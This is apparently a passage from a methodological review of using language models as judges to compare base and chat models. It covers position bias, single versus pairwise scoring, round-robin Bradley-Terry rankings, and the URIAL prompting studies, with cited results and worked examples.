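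The bias could affect base models in particular. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the MT-Bench models, then had a model rewrite the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones to sound more assertive. All three, including the base model LLaMA-13B, then ranked considerably higher under pairwise grading. Part of a chat model's advantage over its base model in pairwise comparisons may therefore come from a confident tone. The rewriting model may also have cleaned up LLaMA's answers in other ways, so tone may not explain the whole improvement.

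Single scores were more stable in this test but not clearly more accurate. They placed GPT-4 among the three lowest-ranked models, although it had the highest score in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation. If a judge gives most answers nearly the same score, both rewrites and real improvements will rarely change the outcome.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared single scores with pairwise verdicts on ordinary and adversarial answers. MT-Bench and RewardBench-Chat contain ordinary answers from language models. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the benchmark's labels.

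| Judge | MT-Bench: single | MT-Bench: pairs | RewardBench-Chat: single | RewardBench-Chat: pairs | LLMBar: single | LLMBar: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Pairwise grading was more accurate on ordinary answers for all four judges, but single scores were more accurate on adversarial ones. GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy fell only 2 points on adversarial answers, so pairwise grading's weakness on them may be smaller in newer judges.

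Ties probably account for much of the poor result for single scores on MT-Bench, where the judges gave whole numbers. On RewardBench-Chat, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each, which makes exact ties rare. GPT-4o's single scores trailed its pairwise verdicts by 17 points on MT-Bench but by less than 4 on RewardBench-Chat. The two benchmarks also use different questions, so the change in scoring may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

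When pairwise judges choose the worse answer, their explanations often describe its weaknesses correctly. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 did so. In one case, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer that listed many applications over one that described a single robotic vacuum cleaner. When it analysed the answers separately, it identified the list as not following the instruction.

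Jeong and colleagues built a combined method on this observation. The judge writes a separate analysis of each answer, then reads both analyses and chooses between the answers. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on LLMBar from 68.0% to 78.1%, equal to its accuracy with single scores, but lowered its accuracy on MT-Bench from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed on either benchmark. The method needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, but researchers can reuse an analysis when the same answer appears in another comparison.

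Whether single scores or pairwise verdicts work better for comparing base and chat models may depend on how the answers differ. When the chat model's answer is polished but wrong and the base model's is untidy but right, the pair resembles those in LLMBar, where single scores do better. Pairwise verdicts are more likely to detect a slight difference in helpfulness between two sound answers.

Some judges work properly in only one format. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested models fine-tuned for judging. Prometheus-13B, trained to give single scores, matched the labelled verdict in only 24.6% of pairs when asked to compare the two answers directly. When it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2%.

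JudgeLM-7B was trained to compare pairs of answers. It judged 82.4% of pairs in its own test set correctly, but its single scores on the Prometheus test set had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. Thakur and colleagues used JudgeLM to grade single answers, which may help explain its large errors on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B. When a researcher switches a specialised judge from one format to the other, any change in the results may reflect the judge's training instead of a difference between the formats.

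### Direct comparison or a third model

Even if a judge ranks all answers consistently, it can favour one model when comparing the base and chat models' answers directly and the other when comparing each model's answers with a third model's. The table uses the same four questions as before. The base model's answers are worth 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the chat model's are all worth 8.

| Comparison | Base model's win rate | Chat model's win rate | Chat advantage |
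|---|---|---|---|
| Directly against each other | 75% | 25% | −50 points |
| Against a third model whose answers are worth 7 | 75% | 100% | +25 points |
| Against a third model whose answers are worth 8.5 | 75% | 0% | −75 points |
| Against a third model whose answers are worth 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With a fixed opponent, a model gets the same credit for every answer that beats the opponent's, whatever the margin. The opponent's quality therefore acts like a cut-off on a rating scale. The chat model does better against a modest opponent because it never fails, but the base model does better against a slightly stronger one because of its three excellent answers.

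The direct comparison measures how often the chat model gives the better answer, which is closer to what most claims about post-training mean. A fixed opponent is useful for ranking many models because each new model needs only one set of comparisons. Comparing all pairs of k models takes k(k − 1)/2 sets, or 190 for 20 models.

The opponents also affect the results for LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. Zheng and colleagues report each model's win rate averaged over the other models in the experiment. On humanities questions, Vicuna's win rate was 47.5% and LLaMA's was 10.1%, a gap of 37.4 points. On mathematics questions, the rates were 18.0% and 7.5%, a gap of 10.5 points. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that post-training helped less with mathematics, since strong opponents such as GPT-4 may have narrowed it.

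### Cycles among three models

A judge's preferences can be non-transitive, meaning that it prefers A to B and B to C but also prefers C to A. This can happen if a different feature stands out in each pair, such as accuracy in the first, detail in the second and tone in the third.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive preferences in AlpacaEval, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare answers from 20 chat models, and averaged the verdicts over both answer orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of questions for a group of three models with clearly different performance, and on 8.5% for a group of three with similar performance.

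GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles between 21% and 23% of the time, whichever models it compared. A judge that picked winners by coin toss would produce them 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore not much better than chance by this measure. Tripathi and colleagues found rates of 7.6% and 10.8% for two Llama 3 judges on another dataset.

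Xu and colleagues found more cycles when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict and when it could declare a tie. A checklist of criteria reduced them slightly.

Cycles can also appear in overall win rates when there are none on any single question. Suppose a judge ranks three models in the order A, B, C on one question; B, C, A on a second; and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three questions. Xu and colleagues found no such cycles among their 20 models when they averaged over both answer orders, but found a few when they showed each pair of answers only once, in a random order.

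Even so, the ranking depended on the opponent. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings, using each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings. These figures don't show how far the other models moved, and many may have swapped places with a close neighbour. A base model and its chat model are often further apart, so they would be less likely to swap.

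### A tournament with a Bradley-Terry model

To avoid depending on one opponent, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. They turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena-Hard also uses. With βᵢ as the strength of model i, its formula is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model about 73%. If Wᵢⱼ is the number of times that model i beat model j, the fitted strengths are those that maximise

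Σ Wᵢⱼ · ln P(i beats j),

summed over all ordered pairs of models. Xu and colleagues add up the judge's probabilities instead of counting whole wins.

Because each model gets a single number, the resulting ranking can't contain a cycle. The fitted strengths are a compromise between all the pairwise results, which can be inconsistent. For example, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Those results imply that GPT-4 Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

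The tournament brought the ranking somewhat closer to human votes. The table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and a Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for style. If there are no ties, tau determines how many of the 190 model pairs the two rankings put in opposite order.

| Method | Tau | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round-robin | 0.684 | 30 |
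| Fixed opponent, length-corrected | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round-robin, length-corrected | 0.863 | 13 |

The round-robin put four or five more pairs in the same order as the human ranking, while correcting for answer length put 17 or 18 more in that order. The length correction helps so much partly because the human ranking also corrects for style.

A full tournament requires many comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller version that matches each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five sets of comparisons this way, instead of one for every existing model. The smaller version's agreement with the human ranking was almost the same as the full tournament's.

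The ranking from a round-robin still depends on which models take part. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the models by their total wins. In the four-question example, if one opponent whose answers are worth 7 joins the base and chat models, the base model gets six wins in total and the chat model gets five. With three such opponents, the base model gets 12 and the chat model gets 13. Adding weak opponents puts the chat model ahead, although the base model still wins three of its four direct comparisons with the chat model.

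## Changing the order in which answers are shown

A judge that compares two answers has to read one of them first, and position bias can then decide the verdict. Suppose that d is how much better the judge finds the chat answer than the base answer, and that the answer in first place gets a bonus of h. The judge picks the chat answer if

chat answer first: d + h > 0

chat answer second: d − h > 0.

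The two verdicts differ only when d lies between −h and h. For a judge that favours the second answer, h is negative. If the bonus is worth half a rating point, order decides every pair less than half a point apart and has no effect on pairs two points apart. The same bias therefore matters much more when two models write answers of nearly equal quality, and a win rate counts each of those narrow verdicts as a full win.

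### One hundred questions in both orders

Suppose a judge compares answers from a base model and its chat model on 100 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the chat answer both times on 30 questions, the base answer both times on 35, and whichever answer comes first on the other 35.

| Procedure | Chat model's win rate | Chat advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer always first | 65% | +30 points |
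| Chat answer always second | 30% | −40 points |
| Average of both orders | 47.5% | −5 points |
| Inconsistent verdicts dropped | 46.2% | −7.7 points |

To see when order can change the winner, let a and b be the shares of questions on which the judge picks the chat answer or the base answer in both orders. Let f and s be the shares on which it picks whichever answer is first or whichever is second. The chat advantage is then

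chat answer always first: (a − b) + (f − s)

chat answer always second: (a − b) − (f − s)

average of both orders: a − b.

The two fixed orders give different winners if |f − s| is larger than |a − b|. Because the four shares add up to 1, this cannot happen when a − b is above one half, which corresponds to an averaged win rate above 75%. A chat model with an averaged win rate above 75% against its base model would therefore win in either order.

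A judge can also change many verdicts when the answers are swapped without favouring either place overall. If f and s are both 20%, the verdict depends on order for 40% of the questions, but the win rate is the same whichever model comes first.

### Rules for combining the orders

The remedy that needs the fewest judge calls is to show each pair once, in a random order. In the example, each of the 35 order-dependent questions becomes a coin toss, so the chat model's expected win rate is 47.5%, the same as the average of both orders. But the result has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the chat model would come out ahead in roughly one run in six. Random order works well only with enough questions for the coin tosses to even out.

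Averaging both orders removes that extra noise but needs twice as many judge calls. It also counts every order-dependent question as half a win for each model, which may be wrong. If the base answer were slightly better on all 35 of those questions, a judge without the bias would give the base model 70 wins out of 100, not 52.5. Averaging cancels the bias towards whichever model comes first, but it can't recover the small quality differences that the bias has hidden.

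This loss can be large. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of the answer pairs in one dataset. If it did so at the same rate when comparing a base model with a chat model, the averaged win rate would be between 39% and 61%, however much better one model was.

Dropping the inconsistent verdicts gives a win rate of a / (a + b). The leading model is always the same as with averaging, but its lead grows, here from 5 points to 7.7. This is appropriate only if the remaining questions are representative of the full set. Usually they are the ones with the clearest differences, so a model that does well mainly on close questions loses credit for them.

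The agreement rule that Zheng and colleagues use, with a tie whenever the two orders conflict, is still current. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, applies it too. If the judge must always name a winner and a tie is worth half a win, the rule gives the same win rate as averaging:

- Two wins give 1 under both rules.
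- Two losses give 0 under both rules.
- One win and one loss average to ½, which is also the value of a tie.

Averaging and the agreement rule can give different results once the judge can declare ties itself. A win in one order and a tie in the other average to ¾, but the agreement rule gives ½ because the model didn't win twice. This difference can change which model is ahead. Suppose the chat model wins 30 of 100 questions in both orders and another 20 in one order with a tie in the other. The base model wins 33 in both orders, and the remaining 17 are ties. The chat model's win rate is 53.5% with averaging and 48.5% with the agreement rule.

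The same problem arises when the judge's verdicts in the two orders differ in strength. If it finds the chat answer much better in one order and slightly worse in the other, Yorke's averaging gives a win and the agreement rule gives a tie. Readers also need to know whether a paper gives half credit for ties. In the first example, a paper that counted only outright wins would report 30% for the chat model and 35% for the base model.

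Researchers can also estimate the position effect and correct for it statistically. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits a separate position effect for each judge from pairs shown to that judge in both orders. Researchers could then use the estimate to adjust verdicts on pairs shown in only one order, if the effect is the same on the new questions.

### Averaging with two judges

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) averaged results over both answer orders and also changed the judge. The paper studied a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of from left to right. Its "base model", LLaDA-8B-Instruct, had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the paper compared two chat models, one before preference optimisation and one after.

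| Test set | GPT-4o mini as judge | GPT-4.1 mini as judge | Cohen's kappa between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| kto-mix-14k | 65.9% | 63.8% | 0.56 |
| UltraFeedback-Binary | 62.3% | 62.2% | 0.61 |

The percentages are the newly trained model's win rates, with each tie counted as half a win. Its lead was similar under both judges, although their verdicts on individual pairs often differed. The 90% confidence intervals are at most about ±2 points, so sampling error alone can't account for the lead.

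The two judges might have agreed less if the order had been fixed. In Yagubyan's experiment with the same two models, GPT-4o mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1 mini did so on 17 of 29, which is consistent with chance. The win rate of 65.9% is a lead of about 32 points, so GPT-4o mini's overall preference for one position would have had to exceed 32 points to reverse it.

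### What makes a verdict depend on order

Researchers noticed the problem soon after they began using language models as judges. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to judge Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT on 80 questions, and found that changing only the order of the answers could make Vicuna win on most of them. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

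Smaller judges could be less consistent. When Zheng and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as a judge, its verdicts were the same in both orders in only 11.2% to 16.2% of cases, depending on the prompt. Some of this inconsistency was a formatting problem, since 22.5% to 78.8% of its outputs were errors.

The largest study of position bias covered here is by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), also called *Judging the Judges* but unrelated to Thakur and colleagues' study. They collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges, on answers by about 40 models to 22 tasks. They measured whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same comparison is repeated, whether it still prefers the same answer when the order is swapped, and whether it favours one position overall. The bias was not random noise, and it varied considerably between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between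 the two answers and only weakly on the length of the text.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports the finding about quality with human-written texts. Judges compared pairs of texts and chose the one that students would find easier. The researchers used teachers' choices to rank the same texts independently. Most of the position bias appeared on pairs that were close together in the teachers' ranking. How often a judge contradicted itself did not reliably indicate how accurately it ranked the whole set. That is less reassuring for a base-chat comparison, which involves only two models. If the two are close in quality, answer order may be able to decide the verdict on most questions.

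Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tried to predict from a single judgment whether swapping the answers would change the verdict. They recorded a judge's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally, just before it wrote its verdict. They then trained a logistic regression on them:

P(verdict changes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where h is now the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The measure of success is the AUROC. This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen pair whose verdict changes than to one whose verdict doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

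| Judge | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | AUROC, JudgeBench | AUROC without activations, JudgeBench | AUROC, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.5% | 17.2% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.3% | 17.3% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 19.2% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.734 |

The predictor without activations used the judge's choice, its stated confidence, the scores it assigned to the two possible verdicts, and the lengths of the answers. Using activations gave better predictions for every judge. The researchers trained the predictor only on JudgeBench, but it also worked on MT-Bench without adjustment.

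On 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts for any judge, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge, so inconsistency between repeated runs doesn't explain the changes. The 2,400 MT-Bench comparisons probably include LLaMA-13B against Vicuna-13B, because pairing all six of Zheng and colleagues' models on every question over two turns gives that number, but Shaik and colleagues don't report a separate rate for that base-chat pair.

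Their data also give some support to counting a conflict as a tie. When the verdict stayed the same after the swap, it matched the correct JudgeBench answer in 60% to 69% of cases. When it changed, the original verdict was correct in only 47% to 51%, which is about chance. One answer in each pair was still better, so a tie means only that the judge couldn't reliably tell which.

A researcher could use such predictions to judge only the risky pairs in both orders, but Shaik and colleagues did not test how many calls this would save. The method also requires access to the judge's activations, which the companies behind closed models don't provide.

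### How much bias newer judges show

The finding that judges almost always choose answer A, from the first version of *JudgeSense*, no longer stands. That version always put the correct answer first, so a judge that picked A every time looked the same as a perfect judge. The researchers withdrew it, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) now presents a rebuilt benchmark that shows each pair in both orders.

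Across 25 judges, the median share of verdicts for the first option was 51.8% when judges chose the more relevant of two passages and 50.4% when they chose the better of two MT-Bench answers. The highest share was 60%. The lowest was 4.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this figure results from its many unreadable outputs and does not show a bias toward the second option.

If every output names a winner, the share of verdicts for the first answer equals ½ + ½ · (f − s). A share of 60% therefore means that f − s is 20 points, and always putting the chat model first would add 20 points to its advantage. Most of the judges in *JudgeSense* would add far less, but its pairs were relatively easy. The relevant passages were paired with passages that people had explicitly rejected, and the MT-Bench pairs all had a clear majority of human votes. Closer pairs would probably produce more bias.

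Norman and colleagues found a wider range on MT-Bench. The share of verdicts for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally had less bias. The researchers had predicted a difference below 5 points for three reasoning judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was below 5, at 3.8.

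The direction of the bias can change with the task. GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer in Yagubyan's experiment but the second in *BayesJudge*, where judges compared summaries. Of its order-dependent verdicts in *BayesJudge*, 273 favoured the second summary and 27 the first. The counts, in the same order, were 794 and 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

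Other recent results look contradictory. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but found it in every "typed decision model", a cheaper kind of judge that gives a verdict without an explanation. However, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2, a recent model, contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the answers were swapped, while Kimi K2.6 did so less often.

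Differences in materials and judges may explain much of this, but so may the choice of measure. A judge can give many order-dependent verdicts and still show no overall preference for a position, because these verdicts can cancel out. Rates of inconsistency aren't always comparable either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. It counts any pair of verdicts that aren't exact opposites as inconsistent, including a win in one order and a tie in the other.

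Researchers comparing base and chat models can report a, b, f and s for their own pairs, along with the number of ties, instead of relying on any of these figures. This requires no more judge calls than averaging, and it shows readers how often order decided the verdict and whether the judge favoured one position.

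## What is averaged: questions, conversation turns and aspects of quality

After choosing a judge, a prompt, a scale and an answer order, researchers still have to decide what to average. A score can combine easy and hard questions, opening and follow-up questions, and separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and tone. If each model is better at some of these, changing the mix can change which one scores higher. This has happened with base-chat pairs, in a dispute over whether a base model with a few examples in its prompt can match its chat version.

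### URIAL: a prompt in place of post-training

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues proposed URIAL, a method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts the same 1,011 tokens of text before every question. The text starts with instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, and to write well-structured, detailed and engaging answers. Three example questions with answers follow, about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of a chat assistant, with a greeting, a numbered list where it fits and a friendly closing line. The answer to the torture question is a refusal that suggests better ways to deal with the theft. The user's question comes last, and the base model answers it by continuing the pattern.

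To test URIAL, Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts, which they call just-eval-instruct. The set contains 800 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and LIMA, and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 graded each answer to an ordinary request separately, scoring it from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and giving a short reason before each score. GPT-4 had no reference answers, so the factuality scores rest on its judgment alone. ChatGPT scored the answers to harmful requests for safety.

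The table compares each base model under URIAL with its developer's chat version. The published average covers six aspects of quality, and the average of five leaves out safety.

| Aspect | Llama 2 7B: URIAL | Llama 2 7B: chat | Mistral 7B: URIAL | Mistral 7B: chat | Llama 2 70B: URIAL | Llama 2 70B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.57 | 4.36 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| Clarity | 4.81 | 4.83 | 4.89 | 4.87 | 4.95 | 4.92 |
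| Factuality | 4.16 | 4.26 | 4.50 | 4.29 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Depth | 3.88 | 3.91 | 4.18 | 3.89 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| Engagement | 4.65 | 4.70 | 4.74 | 4.47 | 4.85 | 4.75 |
| Safety | 4.29 | 5.00 | 4.92 | 4.75 | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| Average of six | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Average of five | 4.34 | 4.36 | 4.58 | 4.38 | 4.69 | 4.60 |

With the URIAL prompt, two of the three base models scored higher than their chat versions. This result depended on the prompt, because with only a simple question-and-answer template, the Llama 2 base models averaged 2.90 (7B) and 3.33 (70B), far below the chat versions.

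Almost all of the Llama 2 7B chat model's lead comes from safety. On ordinary requests it leads by only 0.02 points. The choice of aspects can also change which prompt looks better. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B eight examples instead of three, its safety score rose to 4.97 but its other five scores fell. The longer prompt has a higher average across all six aspects (4.37 against 4.33) but a lower one when safety is excluded (4.25 against 4.34).

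Human annotators approved 94.1% of the GPT-4 explanations they checked. Annotators also compared pairs of answers to 100 of the prompts. For Mistral 7B, they preferred the URIAL answer in 20.0% of cases and the chat model's in 8.9%, and called the rest ties. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 16.5% and 8.4%. If ties count as half a win, URIAL's win rates are about 56% and 54%. The standard error with 100 prompts is about 2.5 points, so these results support at most a small lead for the base models. They are stronger evidence that people saw little difference, since annotators called more than 70% of the pairs ties.

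Strong models also score near the top of the test's scale, which makes them hard to tell apart. GPT-4's own answers (March 2023 version) averaged 4.79, only 0.05 points more than those of Llama 2 70B with URIAL. On MT-Bench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, the same two models are almost 1.9 points apart. A small gap on just-eval-instruct is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

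### Counting the follow-up question

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench to compare nine base models, prompted with URIAL, with their chat versions. Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 gave each answer a single overall score.

| Pair | First turn: URIAL | First turn: chat | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: chat | Chat advantage, first turn | Chat advantage, both turns |
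|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 | +1.39 | +1.70 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 | +1.45 | +2.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | +1.25 | +2.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 | +1.32 | +1.87 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | +1.07 | +1.37 |
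| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | +0.50 | +0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | +1.00 | +2.49 |

Averaging both turns reverses two rankings. On the first turn alone, Mistral 7B v0.1 with URIAL leads its chat version by 7.49 to 7.31, and Llama 2 70B with URIAL leads its chat version by 7.61 to 7.37. On the average of both turns, the chat versions lead by 6.85 to 6.67 for Mistral and 7.20 to 7.11 for Llama 2.

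If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the chat advantages on the two turns and w is the weight on the second, the combined advantage is

Δ(w) = (1 − w) · Δ₁ + w · Δ₂,

which is zero when w = −Δ₁ / (Δ₂ − Δ₁). For Mistral 7B v0.1 this is 0.18 / 0.71, or about 25%. For Llama 2 70B it is about 36%. The chat version wins whenever the second turn has more weight than that, and MT-Bench gives it 50%. A researcher who cares mostly about single requests could justify a lower weight, and would then name the other winner.

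The reversals are between models with nearly equal scores. Zhao and colleagues report first-turn scores of 8.06 and 7.92 for the chat version of Mistral 7B v0.2 in two different experiments, a difference of 0.14 points. The base models' first-turn leads of 0.18 and 0.24 aren't much larger. However, the chat advantage is larger on the second turn than on the first in all nine pairs, so the effect of the follow-up question is unlikely to be noise.

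The mix of subjects matters just as much for Mistral 7B v0.1. Its chat version scored 1.40 points higher on reasoning and 1.10 higher on writing, while the base model with URIAL scored 1.00 higher on extracting information from a text and 0.58 higher on science. Without the ten reasoning questions, both models would average 6.93. The chat version of Llama 2 70B stays ahead whichever of the eight categories is left out.

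Zhao and colleagues suspected that URIAL did badly on follow-up questions because its examples contain none. They extended each example to two turns and retested two base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, which cut the chat model's advantage on that turn from 2.42 to 1.29, so almost half of the gap had come from the prompt. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the score rose only from 5.55 to 5.68, although a different set of two-turn examples raised it to 6.31.

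They also searched for better examples by trying 100 candidates and keeping those that raised the first-turn MT-Bench score most. With three of these examples added to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81, compared with 8.27 for its chat version. Some of this gain may come from fitting the prompt to the test questions. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the first added example raised the MT-Bench score from 7.00 to 7.52 but lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 8.2% to 7.5%, so which prompt is better depends on the benchmark.

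### Decoding settings for base models

A base model's score also depends on decoding, the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, the program always chooses the most probable token. Base models tend to repeat themselves at this setting, so researchers often add a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. At higher temperatures, the program sometimes chooses an improbable token, and a single one can make the rest of a base model's answer worse.

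The URIAL experiments used temperature 0 for all models and a repetition penalty for base models only. Lin and colleagues' paper gives the penalty as 1.1, but Zhao and colleagues found 1.15 in the code and used that. MT-Bench's standard settings have no penalty and vary the temperature by subject.

With URIAL's decoding settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL's three examples, a gain of only 0.39 points. When Zhao and colleagues varied the settings, the base model's score without examples changed considerably, and temperature mattered most. URIAL's score dropped noticeably only at temperature 1 with no limit on improbable tokens. The chat version did about equally well with every setting.

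A researcher can therefore make the same post-training look more or less effective by changing the temperature. Temperature 0 with a penalty shows how well a base model can answer under favourable conditions. If users will run both models at a higher temperature, the larger gap at that temperature is the relevant one. Part of the benefit of post-training there is that the chat model's less probable tokens are still good.

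The examples look more important on AlpacaEval. Mistral 7B v0.2's length-corrected win rate rose from 2.9% without examples to 8.2% with URIAL, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 3.0% to 7.3%. Even the improved answers usually lose to those of GPT-4 Turbo, the much stronger model that AlpacaEval uses for comparison.

### What changed between the two papers

Lin and colleagues concluded that URIAL can match or beat post-training when the base model is strong, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that it usually falls short. Their evaluations differ in several ways.

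| | Lin and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 ordinary requests, about 80 of them from MT-Bench, and 200 harmful ones | the 80 MT-Bench questions |
| Turns | one | two |
| Ratings | six aspects, each from 1 to 5 | one overall score from 1 to 10 |
| Judge | GPT-4, with ChatGPT for safety | GPT-4 |
| Official base-chat pairs | three | nine, including the same three |

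Only some of these effects can be separated. In Lin and colleagues' data, GPT-4 scored five aspects of the same answers in one reply, so different questions or a different judge can't explain a change of winner between those aspects. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the judge, scale and models are the same in both turns. But the follow-up questions are new, and each model's context includes its own first answer, so the second-turn gap measures more than the ability to continue a conversation.

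The two papers report the same winners for the three shared pairs when only first turns are counted. The chat version wins for Llama 2 7B, and the base version wins for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B. The disagreement over which version wins therefore comes from the follow-up questions and the six added pairs.

The size of the gap is harder to explain. The Llama 2 7B chat model leads by 0.02 points out of 5 on Lin and colleagues' ordinary requests, but by 1.39 out of 10 on the first turn of MT-Bench. MT-Bench has a larger share of mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, and it also uses a different scale and judging prompt. Separating these effects would require grading each set of answers with both prompts, which neither paper did. Zhao and colleagues also took most of the URIAL models' scores from Lin and colleagues' online repository, not from the run that produced the chat models'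 scores.

The added pairs differ in more than post-training. From Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, the chat version's two-turn average rose by 0.79 points, while the base model's score with URIAL fell by 0.40. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the chat version's average rose by 1.54 and the base model's fell by 0.71. The newer base models seem unlikely to be worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that different base models do best with different examples, and that Lin and colleagues chose theirs using the older models. If so, part of the larger chat advantage on newer models comes from an outdated prompt.

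### Later tests with the same prompt

Which model in a pair wins can depend on what is measured. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the Llama 2 models on several benchmarks. (This is not the Huang, Qu and colleagues group that studied fine-tuned judges.) The table shows results for the 70B pair. The chat model had no system prompt in any row except the top one.

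| Test | Scoring | Base with URIAL | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of just-eval-instruct, 200 prompts | GPT-4o, six aspects | 4.83 | 4.73 at most |
| MT-Bench, first turn | overall score out of 10 | 6.34 | 6.65 |
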